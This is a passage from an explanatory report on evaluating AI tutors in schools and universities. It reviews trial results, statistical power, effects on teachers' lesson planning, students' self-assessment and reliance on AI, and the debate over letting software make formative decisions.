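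The difference between the ChatGPT and human tutor groups was not significant, so the study doesn't show that ChatGPT beat the tutors. If ChatGPT's help had an effect of 0.35 and the tutors' help 0.25, only ChatGPT's effect would be significant in a trial that can detect only effects above 0.3, although the two are barely different. The study also can't show that the two are equivalent, although its title suggests they are, because a trial of this size could miss a moderate difference. Oreopoulos and colleagues note that a person had to check ChatGPT's suggestions first.

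Meta-analyses can combine small trials like this one, but there aren't many good trials to combine. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* pools four studies of teaching surgical skills through simulation, with 268 participants in total. One of the studies wasn't randomised. Experts rated the work of people trained by AI 0.20 points higher than that of people with human instructors, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.39. These are points on a rating scale, so the difference isn't comparable with the effect sizes from schools. The review rates the certainty of the evidence as low. The AI groups also reported more unhelpful mental effort.

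*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* examines why the effects of generative AI differ between university studies, and finds no significant differences by discipline, length of use or type of test. Studies of GPT-4 didn't show significantly larger effects than studies of GPT-3.5, perhaps because the tasks seldom needed the stronger model. That is a reason not to assume that each new model will teach better, but there may have been too few studies to detect any of these differences.

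A pooled figure can also mislead if it mixes tests that students take with the tool and tests they take without it. Bastani and colleagues' trial found a large gain on tests with the tool and a loss on tests without it. Oreopoulos and colleagues cite a 2026 Stanford review of AI in schools, which found that AI often improves results while students have access to it, but that evidence on independent learning is limited and mixed.

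Older research gives a more useful range for planning a trial. According to Oreopoulos and Low, experiments with mathematics practice software generally find effects of 0.05 to 0.20, and human tutoring averages about 0.3. A school that expects an AI tutor to match a human tutor is therefore expecting a larger effect than most of this software has had.

### Finding the link that failed

A trial that finds no benefit leaves open whether a school should drop the tool, repair it or introduce it differently. The answer depends on what went wrong between the student's work and the test:

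| What failed | How it looks in the data | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Few students ever open the tool | About 15% of the Maryland students with access used the assistant |
| Diagnosis | Students follow the advice but keep making the original mistake | Hard to find, because trials seldom check the tutor's diagnoses |
| Message | Practice improves, but unaided results don't | GPT Base, which students could use to get answers |
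| Use | Students open the tool but do little thinking with it | Khanmigo, where 14.5% of messages contained a question or reasoning |
| Displacement | Students do less of something else that was helping them | NUMI's AI group completed fewer questions; possibly Maryland |

Oreopoulos and Low could match every message to the exercise the student was doing, which let them identify weak use as a likely problem. They could also rule out one kind of displacement, because students in both groups attended 94% of their remedial sessions. But they didn't test whether Khanmigo diagnosed mistakes correctly or replied well, so its replies might still have limited learning if students had used it more.

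The NUMI trial traces the effects of AI further by recording what students did after each mistake, how long they took and what they remembered a week later. It also shows displacement within a single lesson, as students with the tutor worked more slowly and some had less time for the second exercise. A poor result on that exercise could mean that the tutor taught it badly or that students never reached it. The researchers therefore gave more weight to the first exercise, which nearly everyone attempted.

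The Maryland researchers recorded both use and participation, but the two results are hard to reconcile. Access failed for most students, which would normally lead to no effect rather than a large loss. Liu and colleagues also classified students' requests. About 74% were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. The assistant often had no student work to respond to, so the trial tested little formative assessment. It can't show whether an assistant that commented on students' work would have helped.

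When students lack access to a tool or don't use it, making it more prominent may not be enough. In January 2026, Khan Academy changed Khanmigo so that its chat window opened by default, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students sent messages. Human support can also fall short. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two trials of an AI reading and writing platform in elementary schools. Nearly half of the children who were meant to use it alone never did, despite having time set aside for it. Adding a human tutor to encourage them raised use by one to four minutes a week but, according to Oreopoulos and Low, didn't raise achievement.

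### Why the results differ

The more successful tutors generally didn't wait for students to ask for help. On Eedi, a mistake started a conversation, and on NUMI it started a step-by-step explanation. Both systems responded at a moment of contingency, when the student had just shown a need for help. Khanmigo and the Maryland assistant relied on students to recognise that need and put it into words, which badly confused students may be the least able to do.

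The trials fit this explanation but are weak evidence for it, because they differ in many other ways. People supervised LearnLM, Kestin and colleagues taught Harvard students, and the comparison groups had anything from textbooks to expert tutors. The length of the trials also matters, since the largest advantages come from tests taken minutes or hours after the help, while the two-year Khanmigo trial found a small one. Researchers could test the explanation directly by giving every student the same tutor and randomly deciding whether it starts the conversation after a mistake or waits for the student to do so.

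### Who gained and who lost

In the Maryland trial, the estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to go to university. The doubts about the main result apply slightly less strongly here, because an instructor who marks everyone strictly lowers both groups' marks and should leave the gap between them roughly the same. The difference is worth testing again, particularly because students with weaker school records generally used the assistant more.

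Oreopoulos and Low found no clear differences in Khanmigo's effect by students' background or earlier results, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out moderate differences. Everyone in their trial was already behind in mathematics, so it provides little evidence about stronger students. The Goblins study found that the tool reached some English learners and students with disabilities, possibly because it could talk with them aloud in several languages. Reaching them is an achievement, but the study can't show that they learned more as a result.

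Trials need to be much larger to test whether a tutor's effect differs between students from different backgrounds. If half the students in each group come from one background and half from another, detecting a difference of 0.2 between the effects on the two halves takes four times as many students as detecting an average effect of 0.2. If students are assigned individually, that means about 1,570 in each group instead of 392. A developer whose tutor has hundreds of thousands of users could run a trial of that size, but a single school could not.

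## Checking what the tool does to teachers' decisions and students' own judgement

An AI tutor can raise results on an unaided test and still do harm that the test doesn't measure. The teacher may stop reading students' work because the software reads it, and students may learn to solve equations without learning to notice when a solution is wrong. Most AI tutors support only the exchange between one student and the software, so an evaluator has to check separately how the tool affects decisions by teachers, classmates and the students themselves.

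### Does the report change the next lesson?

Many tools send teachers a summary of what students have asked or got wrong. Teachers want this information. One teacher in *Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026) hoped to see which step of a worksheet students had reached and "who's struggling". *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025) describes a tool that lists a class's most common questions and mistakes, and reports that teachers used the lists to adjust their lessons. But teachers found the summaries less informative when students had written very little, which is a serious limitation if students write as little as most did to Khanmigo.

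Teachers seem to trust AI tools more to describe students' work than to give teaching advice. In *LearnLens* (2025), teachers were confident in AI summaries of students' answers but sceptical of the software's suggested changes to their lesson plans. Their scepticism is sensible, since teachers know things about their class that the software doesn't. But their confidence doesn't show that the summaries were accurate, so an evaluator should check a sample against the students' answers.

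Hardly any of this research tests how the tools affect teachers' decisions. In *Designing Gaze Analytics for ELA Instruction* (2025), five teachers rated a sample report. *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (2026) describes another prototype and reports that its effect on teaching decisions has not yet been studied.

A more direct test is to compare lesson plans:

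1. Give 80 teachers the same thirty fractions papers and 20 minutes to plan the next lesson, with reasons.
2. Give a random half of them the tool's report on those papers, and give everyone ten more minutes to revise the plan.
3. Put all the plans in the same format and remove any mention of the report.
4. Ask experts who have studied the papers closely to compare each teacher's two plans, without telling them which came first or who saw the report.

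The results might look like this:

| Revised plan, compared with the first | Teachers with the report | Teachers without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better | 14 | 8 |
| Worse | 6 | 4 |
| Unchanged | 20 | 28 |

Among the 40 teachers who had the report, eight more plans improved than got worse, or 20%. Among the 40 who didn't, four more improved than got worse, or 10%, because some teachers improve a plan just by thinking about it for longer. The report therefore adds about 10 percentage points, but chance could easily produce a difference that small in groups of this size. Detecting it reliably would take nearly 600 teachers in each group, or fewer if every teacher planned for several classes.

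A teacher may keep the same plan but have better reasons for it, so the experts should also check the teachers' reasons against the students' papers. "Half the class adds the denominators" is a good reason if the papers show this, but "The report recommended it" is not. The evaluator could also put a false claim in some of the reports and count how many teachers build a lesson on it despite having the papers in front of them.

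*An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (2025) describes a partial precedent for this test, a study by Fan and colleagues in which 12 teachers gave higher ratings to plans made with an AI planning tool. The study didn't involve a report on a particular class, though, so it tested whether AI helps people write good plans in general.

### Tools that advise human tutors

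The best-known trial of AI advice for people who teach took place in spring 2024, so it is now mainly of historical interest. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) studied 783 tutors who taught mathematics by online chat to about 1,000 American students in grades 3 to 6. A randomly chosen half of the tutors had a button that produced three suggested replies to a student's mistake. The tutor could use one, edit it, ask for others or ignore them all.

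Students passed the short test at the end of a session 66% of the time if their tutor had the button and 62% if not. For students of the lowest-rated tutors, the pass rate rose from 56% to 65%, about as high as for students of the better tutors without the tool. The tool cost around $20 per tutor per year. Tutors who had it asked students to explain their thinking about 10% more often and gave less generic praise. However, requests for explanations made up only about 3% of all tutors' messages, so the increase was a small change in what students experienced.

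Wang and colleagues originally planned to judge the tool by an end-of-year standardised test, but they found no significant gain on it. The trial was a poor test of this outcome, because it lasted about two months and students kept moving between tutors who had the tool and tutors who didn't. The results show that AI advice can help a weak tutor get a student through a lesson, which is useful, but they don't show whether the student remembers it later or whether the tutor learned anything. To find out whether tutors learn, researchers could remove the tool after a term and compare the tutors' replies with those of tutors who never had it.

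In the Eedi trial, the human tutors' edits to LearnLM's messages show what they thought the AI was missing. According to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 44% of the edits changed the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a student had understood or lost patience. Another 20% changed the tone. Three of the five tutors interviewed said they had picked up new ways of teaching. One had previously tried to work out students' misconceptions alone, but had begun asking them, "what made you think that was the answer?"

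The tutors approved most drafts unchanged, which can mean that the drafts were good or that the tutors had stopped reading closely. A later review found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts, so the tutors had few errors to catch. In a longer trial, an evaluator could insert occasional faulty drafts, with a safeguard to keep them from reaching students, and see whether tutors catch them.

Teachers can also decide how the tool itself works. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that 7,200 students did better in supervised exams when their instructors designed the AI tools for their own courses. This is encouraging after the Maryland trial, but researchers would have to compare these tools with a centrally designed one in the same courses to show that the instructors' control made the difference.

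### Sadler's three conditions

Sadler argued that students can improve only if they know what good work is, can monitor their own work while producing it, and have a range of moves for making it better. As Wiliam quotes him, the student needs "a concept of quality roughly similar to that held by the teacher". An AI tutor can supply all three for as long as it is switched on, so an evaluator has to test students without it:

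| Condition | Test without the tool | Sign of trouble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowing what quality is | Students rank five unfamiliar essays and explain the order | They prefer the longest essay, or can't give reasons |
| Monitoring their own work | Students mark the weakest paragraph of a draft before anyone comments on it | Their choices match a teacher's no better than chance |
| Having moves to improve it | Students name two ways to fix that paragraph and try one | They can see that it is weak but only correct the spelling |

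Students should take these tests before they start using the tool and again a term later. A comparison group that doesn't use the tool should take them at the same times, because most students get better at judging their work as they learn the subject.

### Comparing predicted and actual scores

A simpler check on monitoring is to ask students to predict their score on an unaided test just before they get the result. For each student,

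gap = predicted score − actual score

A positive gap means overconfidence. Here are four students:

| Student | Predicted | Actual | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amina | 80 | 60 | +20 |
| Ben | 60 | 80 | −20 |
| Chloe | 70 | 65 | +5 |
| Dev | 50 | 55 | −5 |

The students were wrong by 12.5 marks on average, and only Chloe and Dev came within 10. The average gap is still 0 because the overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Amina may stop revising too early, and Ben may waste a week on a topic he already knows. An evaluator should therefore report the average size of the gaps as well as the average gap.

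Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Access*, used a measure like this in a four-week statistics course at the University of Tehran. Some students practised without AI, some used a chatbot freely, and some used the same chatbot after training in how to ask for hints and check its answers. After each topic, students rated their understanding from 1 to 10. The researchers multiplied each rating by 10 and subtracted the student's score on an unaided quiz or exam.

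| Group | Average gap, last topic | Average gap, final exam | Ratings within 10 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | +17.4 | +7.7 | 33% |
| Free use | −14.4 | −8.3 | 39% |
| Guided use | −1.0 | +4.0 | 43% |

Fewer than half of the guided group's ratings were within 10 points, so large errors in both directions must have cancelled out to give the average gap of −1.0. Only 37 students remained in the analysis, and the researchers hadn't assigned them to groups at random. Also, a student who rates their understanding at 7 out of 10 isn't necessarily predicting a score of 70. The results, which Amanlou and colleagues call exploratory, are best treated as a reason to run a larger trial.

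Free use of AI was associated with underconfidence in the Tehran study, but other research has found overconfidence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which people scored about three points higher with AI but overestimated their performance by about four points. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Fernandes's participants were judging work they had done with AI, while the Tehran students' ratings were compared with tests they took without it. Evaluators should always tell students whether they are predicting their performance with AI or without it.

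Averages can also hide a small group of students who badly overestimate what they can do. *Measuring Student Self-Assessment against Viva-Demonstrated Mastery in a Large First-Year Programming Course* (2026), which did not test AI, compared the tasks that 203 students said they could do with what they could show in an oral exam. 159 students could do everything they had claimed, and the other 44 accounted for all 208 overestimates. Three students claimed all nine of the hardest late tasks and could demonstrate none of them. If an AI tutor led ten more students to overestimate themselves this badly, the class average would barely change.

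### Relying on the tool at the right times

Students also have to judge when to use the tool and whether to believe it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. A randomly chosen group could use AI. On unaided tests, this group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other students the same day and 3.9 points higher a week later. When asked how much AI had helped or would have helped, students who could use it gave estimates close to the measured effect, while the others overestimated it.

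The gains lasted for students who mainly had the AI explain things but faded for those who had it write for them, although the latter had handed in better essays on the day. This fits the idea of AI as a crutch, but only 9% of the AI users, probably about seven people, had it write for them, and they had chosen to work that way.

To measure reliance, an evaluator has to look separately at what students do when the AI is right and when it is wrong, as *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) illustrates. The paper concludes from 315 conversations with ChatGPT about quiz problems that students didn't over-rely on AI. In 46 of the conversations, students ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly, while in only 13 did they follow advice that was both incorrect and irrelevant and get the answer wrong. But ChatGPT seems to have given such bad advice rarely. When it did, students followed the advice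 and answered wrongly more often than they rejected it and answered correctly, which happened in nine conversations.

Asking students how much they rely on AI is unlikely to help. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), a study of people in general, participants used AI on 47% of tasks, compared with a predicted 33%. *Beyond the Benefits* (2025), a review of research in computing education, cites a study in which students couldn't tell whether they understood an AI's answers or were just repeating them.

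The students who most need a tutor may be the least able to judge its advice. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) cites research in which stronger beginners ignored an AI's poor suggestions, while the same kind of suggestions led struggling beginners further off course. It recommends giving students regular practice with AI answers that are right, obviously wrong, subtly wrong, or right for the wrong reason, along with an independent way to check them. In mathematics, a student could substitute the tutor's value of *x* back into the equation. An essay has no such check, so the student has to know what a good argument looks like, which is Sadler's first condition again.

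### What happens between classmates

Little evidence exists on how AI feedback affects the feedback that students give one another. *Writing With Machines and Peers* (2025) reports the reflections of students who received both kinds. Most valued the combination. Some used AI to find examples quickly, then asked classmates whether the examples were any good. Others preferred their classmates' comments, and one found the AI's "so lengthy as to be almost unhelpful". Some were reassured when both sources gave the same feedback. Such agreement should be less reassuring if the classmate has pasted the draft into the same AI.

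These are students' own accounts of receiving comments. They don't cover the practice that Carless and Boud think students get from writing comments. If a school replaces peer review with an AI tool, its students could get better comments on every draft but lose that practice. To test for this, an evaluator could randomly assign some classes to AI feedback alone and others to AI feedback plus peer review. At the end of term, all the students would comment on the same unfamiliar essay, and teachers would rate the comments without knowing which class they came from.

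### Should teachers hand over the reading?

In 2023, science education researchers argued over whether AI belongs in formative assessment. *Ethical Dilemmas in Current Uses of AI in Science Education* traces the argument to a program that Zhai, He and Krajcik had trained to score middle-school students' drawings and explanations of moving particles. The program's agreement with human scorers, measured by kappa, was between 0.64 and 0.82. But unexpected details in the drawings, such as a cup around the particles, caused errors, and Zhai, He and Krajcik suggested restricting the tasks so that students' answers would vary less.

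Li, Reigh, He and Miller replied that this defeats the purpose. In their view, formative assessment should help teachers notice the many ways students make sense of science, and a program that recognises only the expected ways can't do that. They added that such programs may penalise students whose language differs from the norm, and that working to understand students' ideas is central to teaching and shouldn't be "outsourced".

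Zhai and Nehm (2023), in *AI and formative assessment*, answered that no single assessment captures everything about a student's thinking, that claims of bias need empirical testing, and that AI scores are only one part of formative assessment. They expect AI to save teachers time and give them useful information. Watkins, in *Pedagogical Responsibility in the Age of AI*, objected separately to the article's subtitle, "The train has left the station". Watkins thinks that such talk of inevitability takes away teachers' choice, and that teachers should learn to judge whether to use these tools as well as how.

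Newer models may well handle a cup in a drawing, so that part of the argument depends on the technology, but the point about outsourcing does not. One of the eight students in Watkins's class, most of whom were future teachers, suggested letting the software pass the obvious cases and reading only the failures. On the quiz with 0.45 and 0.2, a teacher who did this would never see the students who misunderstand decimals, because they all pass.

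Li and colleagues' worry could also be tested by asking teachers, after a term with or without the tool, to predict which wrong answers their own students will give to ten new questions. If those with the tool predict worse, using it has probably made them know their students less well. If they predict better, reading a good summary may be a reasonable substitute for reading every paper.

Wiliam is cautious about AI but sees uses for it. According to the notes for a 2026 episode of the Mr Barton Maths Podcast, he distinguishes offloading, in which AI extends a person's thinking, from outsourcing, in which AI does the thinking. He considers the evidence thin and warns that mistakes in education take a long time to show. His example is Reading Recovery, a programme for struggling young readers whose early promise later faded. He thinks AI could help teachers spot misconceptions, choose follow-up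 questions and group pupils. He also sees a tension between collecting more classroom data and keeping classrooms safe places to be wrong. He favours AI coaching that teachers control, and is working with one such company product, Aristotal. In EdTechnical's *Assessment in Education* in 2025, he discussed the limits of AI feedback and its potential to improve relations between teachers and students.

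The hope that AI will free teachers for better work has some support. In the Eedi trial, 14 of the 17 tutors chose the ability to support several students at once as LearnLM's most useful feature. But teachers may not get to use the time they save on marking for formative assessment, since a school could respond by giving them larger classes. An evaluator could ask teachers to keep a diary of the minutes they spend talking with students about their work, for two weeks before the tool arrives and two weeks after.

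### Can software be the one that decides?

The definition names only teachers, learners and peers, but the theory can cover some machines. Wiliam includes arrangements that a teacher sets up in advance and doesn't run in person, and quotes Philippe Perrenoud on regulation of learning "run by technologies". A rule-based tutor that follows a sequence the teacher has chosen fits this description, but a chatbot whose replies no teacher has planned or will read fits it less easily.

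Some researchers want people to keep making the decisions. *Transforming pedagogy with GenAI-supported formative assessment* (2026) argues that AI can support moments of contingency but has "agency without intelligence", so its value depends on how teachers interpret and use it. That isn't a strong reason to exclude software, because we can check whether a decision was better founded without settling whether the software that made it is intelligent.

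A better reason for caution is that software can't take responsibility for learning. Black and Wiliam describe teachers and learners as "jointly and severally liable" for it, meaning that each must do what they can to make up for the other's failures. If an AI tutor keeps setting the wrong exercises, a person has to notice and step in. So it seems reasonable to count software's well-founded decisions as formative, provided that a teacher or student can see and overrule them. An evaluator should check that teachers or students sometimes do overrule them.

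An evaluator should also consider how many decisions the tool should leave to the student. Prompiengchai, Narreddy and Joordens (2025), in *A Practical Guide for Supporting Formative Assessment and Feedback Using Generative AI*, compare a language model to a satnav. The student drives, the teacher plans the route, and either can ignore the directions. They want students to direct their own learning eventually, but many drivers follow a satnav for years without learning the way. Similarly, a tutor that always picks the right exercise might teach students a lot of algebra but give them no practice in deciding what to study. To test this, an evaluator could turn off the recommendations for a week, let students choose from five exercises, and compare their choices with what their teacher would have chosen.
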